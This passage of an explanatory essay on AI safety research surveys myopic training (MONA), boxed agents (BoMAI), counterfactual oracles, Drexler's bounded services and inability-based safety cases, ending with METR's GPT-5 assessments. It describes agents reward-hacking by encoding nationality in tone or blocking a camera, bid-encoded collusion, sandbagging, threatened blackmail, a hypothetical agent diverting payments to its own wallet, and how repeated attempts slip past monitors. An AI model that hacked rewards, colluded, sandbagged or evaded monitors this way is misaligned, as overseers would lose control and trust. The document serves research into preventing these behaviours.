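Ordinary training took the agent to a nearly perfect score. The monitor, which checked every summary for hints of nationality, imposed an average penalty of less than 0.002 out of 1. The agent had conveyed each applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income, which needed careful consideration. Swapping nationalities across the applications greatly reduced the agent's score, confirming that its decisions depended on them. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, also avoided the monitor's penalty, and was unaffected by the swap.

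The monitor itself had little effect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

In a variant of the loan task, MONA's protection disappeared once approval depended on an outcome. The researchers based the approval for a summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to slant its summaries until the frozen copy made the profitable decision, even though no reward passed back from the agent's own second step.

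### Fifty steps in a gridworld

The third test is much simpler but has longer episodes, of up to fifty steps. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes into a hole, with a reward of 1 per box and a penalty of 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. A hacking agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole.

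The researchers computed the best policy for doing the task as intended, and based the approval for each action on the value of the resulting position under that policy. With this approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box, while agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to block the camera. The researchers also started training from an agent that always hacked, and MONA taught it the intended behaviour.

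*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) quantifies the difference between ordinary training and MONA, using data the DeepMind team had released for its neural-network version of the test. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% of episodes hacked and 7.7% done as intended, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. This checks the published result without repeating the full training.

Heath's experiments replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the difference between the two estimates was used as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out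 that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is therefore little evidence about safety, though it does suggest that MONA's near-perfect score depended heavily on an approval signal no real project would have.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude over who would win each auction. The agents experimented with collusion, sometimes by encoding their limits in the size of a bid, but never colluded consistently, so the test couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

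The lower performance in these tests seems worth accepting, because the reward that MONA gave up came from cheating. In other tasks, MONA could also give up good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still catch and fix most reward hacking. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

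Such a system might well work for weeks, but its overseer would have to foresee where each step leads. The researchers could largely arrange that in advance for a grid or a two-step task. The steps would also have to stay small, and the overseer's judgement would have to stay sound after reading weeks of the agent's own work.

### Foreseeing where a step leads

Poor foresight in the approval mainly hurts performance at first. When Farquhar and colleagues added heavy noise to the approval in the gridworld, the one-step agent often failed at the task. Letting the agent optimise over more steps restored its performance, but a long enough horizon brought the hacking back. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate horizons gave strong performance without hacking. The researchers could find such a horizon because they could see when the agent was hacking.

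A developer whose overseer can't predict three weeks ahead would face the same temptation to lengthen the horizon, and would also be tempted to improve the approval with information about outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether an action would help if she had to finish the task herself. At the other end, she waits until the whole task is finished and bases her approval on the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

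Long projects make it easy to drift towards the unsafe end. Suppose a company trains a rating model on past projects, so that it learns which early steps tended to come before a success. The model's approval then rests on past outcomes, even though its ratings don't use the current project's result. An experienced human overseer may likewise rate a type of step highly because it has worked before, without knowing why.

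Defenders answer that an overseer can get help predicting a proposal's consequences. The agent can explain its proposal before the overseer rates it, and the developer can commission forecasts or spend thousands of hours researching a single decision, since this happens during training and needn't be quick. *In defense of maximization* suggests having comparably powerful AI systems look for the strongest objections to a proposed action, or having the overseer moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals. A commenter on the MONA post applies debate to long chains of reasoning. One AI debater might point out that a step merely rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier, and the human would then decide which of two steps was better. The commenter thinks such feedback would be reliable for systems below superhuman level and for chains under a million tokens.

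The same commenter makes a good argument that it is easier to fool someone about the final result of a weeks-long task than about one step of it. If the alternative is to reward the final result, approval only has to be less bad than that. But helping the overseer can cause problems too. Farquhar and colleagues note that traders in a prediction market for the loan task might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack without understanding it.

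### How large a step can get

The researchers count a step as finished when the agent gets a reward or a response that it could act on, such as a reply in a conversation or the result of a web request. They advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, as long as it stays safely below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm.

An agent that acts every ten seconds for three weeks takes about 181,000 actions. A person who spent a minute rating each one would need about 3,000 hours. A member of the MONA team, when asked about agents that use a computer, suggested treating perhaps a hundred clicks as one step. That would cut the rating time to about 30 hours, but the suggestion concerned a fairly weak agent. If the overseer instead rates one report a day, there are only 21 steps, each with more than 8,000 actions. Each rating gives credit to everything the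 agent did that day, so training can reward a hack that takes all day to carry out.

In a modified gridworld where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further before hacking appeared. The safe step size depends on the simplest hack available, and they acknowledge that a developer won't know how simple that is. A more capable agent can also do more harm in a single step, so the safe size should shrink as models improve, just when longer tasks make small steps more work to rate.

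A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. An agent that optimises over a few steps could still learn a longer hack by chance if the preparatory steps happen to be rewarded on their own. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, and that is plausible, but they couldn't prove it formally.

### An early report and the approvals after it

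Suppose an agent spends three weeks finding out why a company's batteries lose capacity. An engineer reads its reports and rates each decision it makes. On the second day the agent runs twelve tests, of which nine point to the electrolyte and three to a faulty seal. It can report all twelve, or report the nine and leave out the other three as bad measurements. The engineer will judge the agent's next twelve decisions by what she has read in the reports.

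Say that she likes to see raw results, and would rate the full report 0.7 and the short one 0.6. The short report tells a simpler story, though, and makes each of the twelve later proposals look better justified, which adds 0.05 to each rating. Ordinary training without discounting credits the short report with

0.6 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.2,

against 0.7 for the full one, and so it favours the omission. MONA compares only 0.6 with 0.7 and favours the full report. This is a multi-step hack, and MONA removes the reward for it.

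Now suppose the engineer is busy and prefers a clean account, so she gives the short report 0.8 and the full one 0.6. The short report now gets the higher reward under MONA as well. The agent doesn't have to plan anything, because the omission is rewarded the same day. But for the rest of the project, the omission makes new work on the electrolyte look sensible to the engineer and a proposal to inspect the seal look like a distraction. Each approval is reasonable given what she knows, but in the third week she approves an expensive change of electrolyte that won't fix the batteries.

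The rule limits incentives however long the task runs. The theorem holds for any number of steps, and in the second case, too, the agent's actions on day two get no credit for anything the engineer approves in week three. Choosing among several trained agents by their final results would weaken this limit, as the experiments with population-based training showed. But the theorem covers only what training rewards. Earlier steps can still influence later approvals, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those approvals will be good.

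An agent can also get aims from sources other than training. In the post, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent might reason about its own goals during the task and take a single action that commits its future selves to them, an idea they credit largely to Richard Ngo's criticisms of myopic training. MONA would not reward this, but a model that otherwise does its work well might do it anyway. A commenter compared the agent's successive steps to generations in an economic model, each of which may try to constrain the next. One of the researchers agreed that such conflicts could arise if the overseer was bad enough.

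The MONA team also expects overseers to correct many of their own mistakes. If an overseer carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the next sensible action is to go back, and she will probably approve that too because she can see the task's history. This works when the history is accurate. In the battery project, the agent wrote the history, and the three missing tests aren't in it. Two AI debaters who read the same reports would be no more able than the engineer to notice the omission, but they could help a great deal if they had the laboratory's own logs.

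The last condition, that the agent's earlier steps haven't distorted the overseer's judgement, remains untested over long episodes. The programming task comes closest, since the tests written in the first step determine the score in the second. But it ends after the second step, and a fixed model rated those tests with no earlier reports to influence it. The gridworld runs for up to fifty steps, but its approval came from values computed in advance for the true position of every box, so an agent that blocked the camera hid nothing from the overseer. Heath's learned raters also saw the true positions. Farquhar and colleagues did vary the quality of foresight and the length of the horizon, at least in the gridworld.

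The core team has since moved on to other work, though one member thought training language models over many steps had become more practical than when the project started. To test directly how much an agent's earlier steps shape its overseers' approval, researchers could show one group of overseers only the agent's reports and another group an independent log of everything it did. If the two groups' ratings diverged over the following weeks, the gap would measure this effect.

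## Boxed agents and oracles whose safety is proved for a fixed episode

MONA's theorem limits what training rewards, however long the task runs. A few designs from 2017 to 2019 were meant to do more. Their designers argued that even an extremely intelligent system would have no use for power over the outside world, provided its episodes ended in a particular way. They stated the time limit explicitly, so we can remove one condition at a time and see which step of the argument fails.

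### A sealed room and a door that ends the episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worry that any very capable agent that maximises reward could get more of it by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward than by doing its task, and more still by first disabling anyone who might interfere. They designed BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence) to make such a takeover pointless.

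The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, m. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the door opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins when an operator starts it and the door locks again. Cohen and colleagues sketch a physical design for the room, with a glass box inside two concrete shells, a near-vacuum around each inner layer, and explosives that go off if air leaks in. They think a large company could afford it.

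At step j of episode i, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

E[ r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,m−1) ].

The agent's rewards are summed only to the end of the episode. Nothing the operator does after leaving can affect that sum, so a plan to gain power outside the room earns no reward. The agent can still benefit from influence inside the room. If the operator is about to leave after step 10 of 100, the agent stands to lose ninety rewards and would gain by talking him into staying.

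BoMAI keeps a record of every earlier episode and uses it to learn how the world works, so it isn't stateless. It also learns from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes but does so less often as the agent has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. The design allows memory across episodes as long as the agent gives no weight to rewards in later episodes.

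### How the proof works

An agent acts on its beliefs, so the door offers no protection until the agent has learned what the door does. The computer stores the operator's reward in a memory cell, and the agent might also come to believe that its reward is whatever that cell eventually contains. The agent could then see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does.

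Cohen and colleagues therefore build a preference for world-models that use less memory during an episode into the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to different world-models before it sees any data. Each world-model is a program that predicts replies and rewards. It has unlimited working memory between episodes, but only ℓ cells while it predicts the events of an episode. Its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A program that models the outside world as frozen during the episode needs cells only for the room. A program in which rewards depend on later tampering must also compute those outside events. If that takes ten extra cells and β is 1/2, its prior probability is about a thousandth of its rival's, other things being equal. Since both programs fit the data equally well, the data don't change this ratio.

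The paper calls a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The agent plans with whichever world-model it currently finds most probable. The theorem states that, as β → 0,

P( from some episode onwards, that world-model is always benign ) → 1.

The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, that the true world-model is among those the agent considers, and that any world-model that predicts almost perfectly without being benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.

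The proof first uses a standard result about Bayesian learning. If the prior gives the true world-model a nonzero probability, the agent's most probable world-model eventually predicts almost perfectly, at least for the actions the agent actually takes.

Next, the proof combines all the world-models that need more memory than the true one into a mixture. The chance that this mixture infinitely often fits the data at least c times better than the true model is at most 1/c. If β is small enough, the true model's prior probability is more than c times the mixture's. The chance that the agent keeps returning to one of the higher-memory models is then below 1/c, or below 1% if c is 100.

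The proof ends by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps returning to models that aren't benign. Any such model it uses in a late episode predicts almost perfectly, so by the second assumption it needs more memory than the truth. But by then the agent has stopped using models that need more memory than the truth, except with a probability that we can make as small as we like by choosing a smaller β.

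Little evidence supports the assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten programs from a public leaderboard and found that those for larger simulated environments tended to use wider neural networks. However, the programs for two environments of the same size used networks of 400 and 1,600 units. They present these results only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

Another weakness is that the theorem guarantees only what happens eventually, with no bound on how long it takes. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that the agent will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. They expect this well before the agent knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. That order is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has been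 trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first episode. BoMAI also can't be run in practice, because it has to simulate the entire world many times over. The later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), repeats that the design isn't practical.

### Opening the room

If the operator can read email during the episode, the agent can print something that makes him write to a colleague, and the colleague's answer can change the reward the operator gives ten steps later. Real rewards then depend on outside events that the agent caused, so the true world-model is no longer benign. This breaks the assumption that models that aren't benign need more memory than the true model, because the true model is now one of them. An agent that learned the true model would learn that it can increase its reward by influencing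 outside events.

The same step fails if the walls stay intact but opening the door no longer ends the episode. On a three-week job, the operator would want to go home at night. He could agree on Monday to do something for the agent and do it after he leaves, and the result could affect the reward he gives on Tuesday.

If the agent also counts rewards from later episodes, the theorem remains true, because it concerns only how an episode's actions affect that same episode's rewards. But a benign world-model no longer makes the agent unambitious. What the operator does between episodes can affect the later rewards, so the agent has a reason to influence him.

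The theorem holds for any finite m, so it would cover a three-week episode if the operator stayed locked in for three weeks. Splitting the job into daily episodes would let him leave each day, but the agent would then have no reason to do groundwork on Monday that helps only on Tuesday. The operator could reward the groundwork on Monday if he could foresee its value, which MONA also requires of its overseer.

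Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after he leaves. This answer depends entirely on the box being sealed, because an agent with an internet connection wouldn't need the operator's help.

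### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads it

An *oracle* is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Sealing it in a room doesn't make it safe, because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would get it released and bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to give that answer, but would also leave it with no reason to answer well.

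Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this with a random event called an erasure. Usually no erasure happens. The oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the prediction automatically. If the question is about a quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the answer is o, the reward is

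R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a rule that rewards accuracy. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². Its expected value after an erasure is

−Var(F | erased) − ( E[F | erased] − o )².

Nobody has read o, so o can't affect F, and the oracle can't change the first term. The second term is highest when o equals E[F | erased], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. An answer that leads to the oracle's release gets no reward, because people read the answer only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of 0.

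Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error went to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not on published ones. The only published prediction that would have come true for this company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have reason to predict 10.5 and so inflate the profit.

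The argument fails if someone reads an erased answer in a log, because o can then affect F, so the oracle can influence the first term. It also fails if the oracle keeps running and can still earn reward after people have read its answer, because an answer that leads to its release can then increase its reward.

The need for indifference to later episodes becomes clear if we add future rewards to the calculation. Let p be the probability of an erasure, V(o) the reward the oracle expects in later episodes after people read o, and V₀ the reward it expects in later episodes after an erasure. An oracle that counts all of these maximises

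p E[ S(F, o) | erased ] + (1 − p) V(o) + p V₀.

If one answer in a hundred is erased, V(o) has 99 times the weight of accuracy. The gain from persuading people to ask easier questions, or to give the oracle control of its own scoring, could outweigh a large loss of accuracy. An oracle that is indifferent to later episodes drops the last two terms, so it has no such incentive. Even if the program is shut down, training or a later copy of the oracle could give it a stake in the next episode.

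Even with the right oracle, users can make the design fail by repeating a question. When an answer is erased, users who still want it might put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could predict this, and its best answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to repeat the question after an erasure.

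Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits answers to a short list of safe ones, and it too needs reward that ends with the episode. Otherwise an oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same if one gave the first five bits of a ten-bit answer and the other gave the rest. They propose checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before running the second. That makes the answers separable, but it rules out questions whose parts people can't check individually.

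The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it has a narrower use than ordinary advice. It can predict a danger that people will avert once they know of it. But it can't predict whether a medical treatment works unless someone would test the treatment even after the answer was erased. It also learns only from erased answers, which are rare and never reach users. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variation in which erasures happen only in the model world the oracle uses for planning. Users then lose no answers, but there are no real erasures to check the predictions against.

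### Services with a budget and a deadline

Keeping an AI in a sealed room suits a single very dangerous system, but not most AI systems, which have to serve customers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that developers deliver even superintelligent abilities as a collection of services, each optimised for "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his standard example, a system could draw on a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate a sentence, and its task would still end once the sentence was translated.

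Drexler bases his case for safety on incentives and does not prove a theorem. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which would mean that a highly intelligent system can have a small goal. Bostrom also argued that many different goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, but Drexler points out that this applies to goals about the indefinite future. For a task with a deadline and a budget, such efforts would be wasteful, and optimising the system for speed and cost would tend to remove them. Building or upgrading a service is also a bounded task, and a separate development process can carry it out and test the result before release.

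If a customer asks for a service that makes as much money as possible forever, this step of the argument fails because gathering resources is no longer a waste. Drexler agrees that people may build such systems and calls the problem particularly difficult. A later deadline also gives less protection, since even the agent that ran a shop for a month had reason to gather resources.

The reset matters to a separate part of Drexler's proposal, in which several oracles check one another's answers. He argues that they would find it hard to collude if they were numerous and varied, and if each was a fixed copy with no memory of earlier questions. If they have memory and a shared record of past answers, they can reward one another for cooperating over time. He lists this among the conditions that help collusion, along with similarity between the systems. Similarity matters more now that a single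 language model can act as translator, programmer and critic, because services that check one another may be copies of the same model. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* revisits the proposal in light of language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

Drexler's design limits what each service knows and does instead of sealing it in a room, and that limit is weaker if services pass work to one another. One service might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might then repeatedly read the plan and carry out its next step. Each call is short, and neither service needs a goal that outlasts a call, but the plan can run for months and include acquiring money or misleading a regulator. The ten-day research campaign that Nijkamp and colleagues ran had much the same structure. Drexler recognises that connected services could come to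 behave like an agent, and asks for more research on how to prevent it.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo doubts that Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) would stay bounded. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote his critique, and he doesn't see how separate services would share that work. He also expects that whatever coordinates the services would need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans, and that companies would remove people from the process once people only slowed it down.

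Drexler answers part of this in his report, noting that developers already build complex products from specialised components, such as the vision and planning systems in a self-driving car. Ngo guesses that Drexler would also build the coordinator from bounded services, and says their real disagreement would then be over how well such a system could compete. Recent agents partly support both views. General models now do jobs that once had separate systems, as Ngo's argument would suggest, but developers still run those models in short sessions.

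### Long-range plans from short episodes

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a broader objection about usefulness in the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*. He asks how a myopic system could design, say, a molecular machine whose whole purpose is to have good effects far in the future. If the design works, he argues, the system as a whole has reasoned about distant consequences, even if each part handles only short-term steps, as each transistor in a computer does.

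BoMAI shows that an agent rewarded only in the short term can still reason about the long term. An operator can ask for a cancer treatment and reward the proposal before the episode ends, within the hour. To make the proposal convincing, the agent may have to reason about biological processes that take years. Cohen and colleagues expect that it could produce groundbreaking research this way, by learning more from its observations than any human could.

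However, the agent earns its reward for convincing the operator, and a convincing treatment might not work. Cohen and colleagues suggest that, once a proposal has turned out to be faulty, a team of operators could ask in a later episode for the best argument against the next one. Because the agent is indifferent to other episodes, it loses no reward by discrediting its own earlier proposals. This approach assumes that people can discover a faulty proposal and learn from it, which is reasonable for a treatment that doctors can try on a few patients, but much less so for a molecular machine that nobody can recall once it is released. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when people carry out the agent's advice. It guarantees only that, in the limit, the agent has no incentive to use the advice to gain power outside the box.

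## Inability arguments and METR's reports on GPT-5

BoMAI, the counterfactual oracle and Drexler's services were designs for systems that might be able to do great harm but would gain nothing from it. Developers of real models have mostly relied on the simpler claim that the model can't do such harm. If the harm takes long, skilled work, this inability argument depends on the capability bound and, less obviously, on the premise that the model carries no state from one run to the next.

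### From a harm to a test result

The claim belongs in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting for a given period. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds. They illustrate these with reasons to believe a diamond is safe from a robber: the robber is an infant and couldn't steal it (inability), he is in jail (control), he isn't the sort of person who steals (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service vouches that the diamond is secure (deference).

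Their inability argument consists of six claims. A red team, whose members play the attacker, has listed ways users or the AI could cause the harm if nobody restricted them. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the real plans. The system fails these tasks even after the developer has trained it on them. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. The system will keep failing throughout the deployment window, the period when it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. Finally, the red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI.

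*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks. In its main scenario, a data analyst with no security training uses a model to attack a power or water supply, and the model makes the analyst as effective as a security professional with one to three years' experience. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding a string of text hidden in a computer system. Testers first measure how well people at both levels do with only an internet search. They then give the model tools, better prompts and extra training until further effort stops helping, a process called elicitation. If the model still can't raise the analyst's score to the professional's level, the developer concludes that it can't provide that help in a real attack. The scenario is deliberately easy, because a model that can't help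 with it is unlikely to help with anything harder.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to a model that secretly pursues its own goals. A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, or that its scheming couldn't do serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Both arguments need a complete list of the relevant capabilities, tests that cover the list and are realistic enough to predict behaviour in use, and good elicitation.

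Clymer and colleagues think this kind of argument can be very strong and that developers can already use it. But they expect it to apply only to fairly weak systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous capability, such as making enough money online to pay for copies of itself.

### Where duration enters

The length of an episode affects nearly every step of the argument, starting with the choice of proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues assume an attacker with up to $1,000 and several weeks, whereas a capture-the-flag challenge is a self-contained puzzle. This mismatch doesn't matter while the model fails the puzzles, because an attack that takes weeks includes many steps that are about as hard. Once the model solves the puzzles, testers need longer tasks to show that it can't put the steps together. Goemans and colleagues say that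 testers can usually turn complex multi-step exercises into capture-the-flag challenges, but Balesni and colleagues point out that realistic tasks spanning long periods are difficult and slow to build.

Long tasks also make it harder to elicit a model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate people doing the task, as the best way to reveal hidden ability. It also guards against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, provided the test cases resemble the training examples. Each step of a long task depends on what the model did earlier, so the model soon reaches situations that the examples didn't contain. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could exploit this to sandbag.

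Every test also has a limit on time or tokens and on the number of attempts, and a failure shows only that the model couldn't finish within those limits. Testers usually start each attempt fresh, so their result applies to a system with notes from earlier attempts only if those notes don't help much.

Clymer and colleagues' fifth claim addresses this last problem. They imagine a system that can't develop a biological weapon when it is released but keeps training on its conversations, including hundreds with biology professors, until it can infer the missing steps. A system that stored the conversations in a file could improve in much the same way. They suggest that developers keep testing the system after release or forecast how far it will improve. Either way, they want a margin of safety, so the system should fail even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. The argument also covers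 only a limited deployment window, and regulators would have to reassess the system before anyone extended it.

The later templates only partly keep this condition. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to track how outsiders improve similar models with new tools, and to revise the safety case if circumstances change. But their template includes no claim about what the system itself learns while in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to meeting the condition. Its sample inability case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and software, and for substantial further training. Once the system exceeds these allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

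Balesni and colleagues' paper states the condition in its worked example, but not among the four assumptions behind inability arguments. The example includes a control argument for an imaginary agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. As part of that argument, the developer has to claim that the agent's capabilities won't increase significantly during its one-year deployment. The attack in the example also depends on state carried from one instance to another. The agent replaces some payment addresses in the data with the address of a digital wallet it controls, and the wallet's credentials remain in its logs, where a later instance might find them.

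The omission mattered little for models with fixed weights and no memory. Testers could also treat it as an elicitation problem and give the model the notes it would have after a year of use. But those notes don't exist before deployment, so testers would have to guess what they might contain.

### Five attempts and three hundred

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain system each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is

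1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% over five attempts, and

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% over three hundred.

A tester who makes five attempts will therefore probably see five failures, while an attacker who makes three hundred will probably get in. If an attempt takes an hour, three hundred take twelve and a half days, well within Goemans and colleagues' several weeks. Their $1,000 would allow a little over $3 per attempt. To rule out a 1% chance of success per attempt with 95% confidence, the tester would need about three hundred failures in a row. At the same confidence, five failures rule out only chances above about 45%.

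Goemans and colleagues don't specify how many attempts a test should include and leave the effect of AI on the frequency of attacks to later research. Tests for catastrophic harms would need far more attempts. Buhl and colleagues' sample case treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people is at least one in ten million per year. If a model ran a million times a year, the average chance per run would have to be below one in ten trillion. Nobody could show that by repeating a test, so the developer would have to rely on the margin of safety.

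When a model fails every attempt at a task, testers can still estimate its small chance of success by splitting the task into steps and multiplying the success rates of the steps. If the model completes each of ten steps 63% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is about 1%. Balesni and colleagues mention this approach and a published critique of it. Multiplying also assumes that the steps are separable, but a mistake in an early step could make later ones much harder.

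Real attempts aren't independent, and the effect on risk depends on why their outcomes are correlated. As METR found with GPT-5, a model may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others of similar length. In the example, the 1% could mean that the model can always break into 1% of systems and never into the rest. Three hundred attempts on a single system picked at random would then succeed only 1% of the time, which helps anyone protecting one particular system. But an attacker willing to break into any system could try three hundred different ones and would again have a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

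Repeated attempts are more dangerous when the agent remembers earlier ones. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of success and records what went wrong after each failure, which raises its next chance by one percentage point. Its chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts is about 90%, compared with 18% without memory. The one-point increase is invented, but a test that resets the agent after every attempt can't measure the real increase.

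Getting caught can also end a series of attempts. In Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical company, an automated monitor misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags. About 1.5% of attacks therefore get through, and the agent fails at half of these, so each attempt has a 0.75% chance of success. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attack. If the agent could keep trying after being caught, three hundred attempts would give it about a 90% chance of succeeding. An inability argument can't rely on the shutdown, because it is supposed to hold even without restrictions.

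### How METR argued that GPT-5 was low-risk

METR used an inability argument when it evaluated two OpenAI models in 2025, GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two threats each time. One was that AI would speed up AI research more than tenfold, or otherwise set off a rapid rise in AI capabilities. The other was rogue replication, in which an AI acquires the resources it needs to run without people and stops people from shutting it down. METR regards both as steps towards an AI takeover, and thinks a takeover is unlikely if AI systems can't do either.

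GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to lead to either threat. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this approach was somewhat circular, since it used the resulting capabilities to define how much further development would be safe. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead made a claim about the following six months.

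The new model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged that this followed the existing trend, then projected the trend to April 2026. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model sixty days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of projecting the same trend would give horizons below 20 hours.

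METR considered even a 20-hour horizon, more than seven times the measured one, too short for either threat. It didn't say how long a horizon would be enough. It did say that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half the time on projects that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. METR also expected the agent to fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, unless reliability improved significantly.

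Speeding up research tenfold would require AIs to do engineering with almost no human oversight, because reviewing and correcting an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it would. Rogue replication would require an agent to work reliably while police and fraud investigators were trying to stop it. METR had also seen agents do worse in messy settings than on its tasks. For example, agents that could solve hard, hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

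This reasoning suits threats that need steady success over a long period. It would be weaker for a harm that needs only one success, because a 50% time horizon gives little information about rare successes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through that point and the 50% horizon, gives roughly a one-in-six chance of success on a 20-hour task. The model failed all five attempts at each of two projects of more than 20 hours, though three of the attempts on each project used an early version. If the true chance were one in six, ten failures in a row would happen about 16% of the time, so these results don't rule out that estimate.

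Sabotage inside an AI company might need to succeed only once. METR had considered this kind of sabotage for GPT-5 but left it out of the second report because METR had found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage an assessment should cover.

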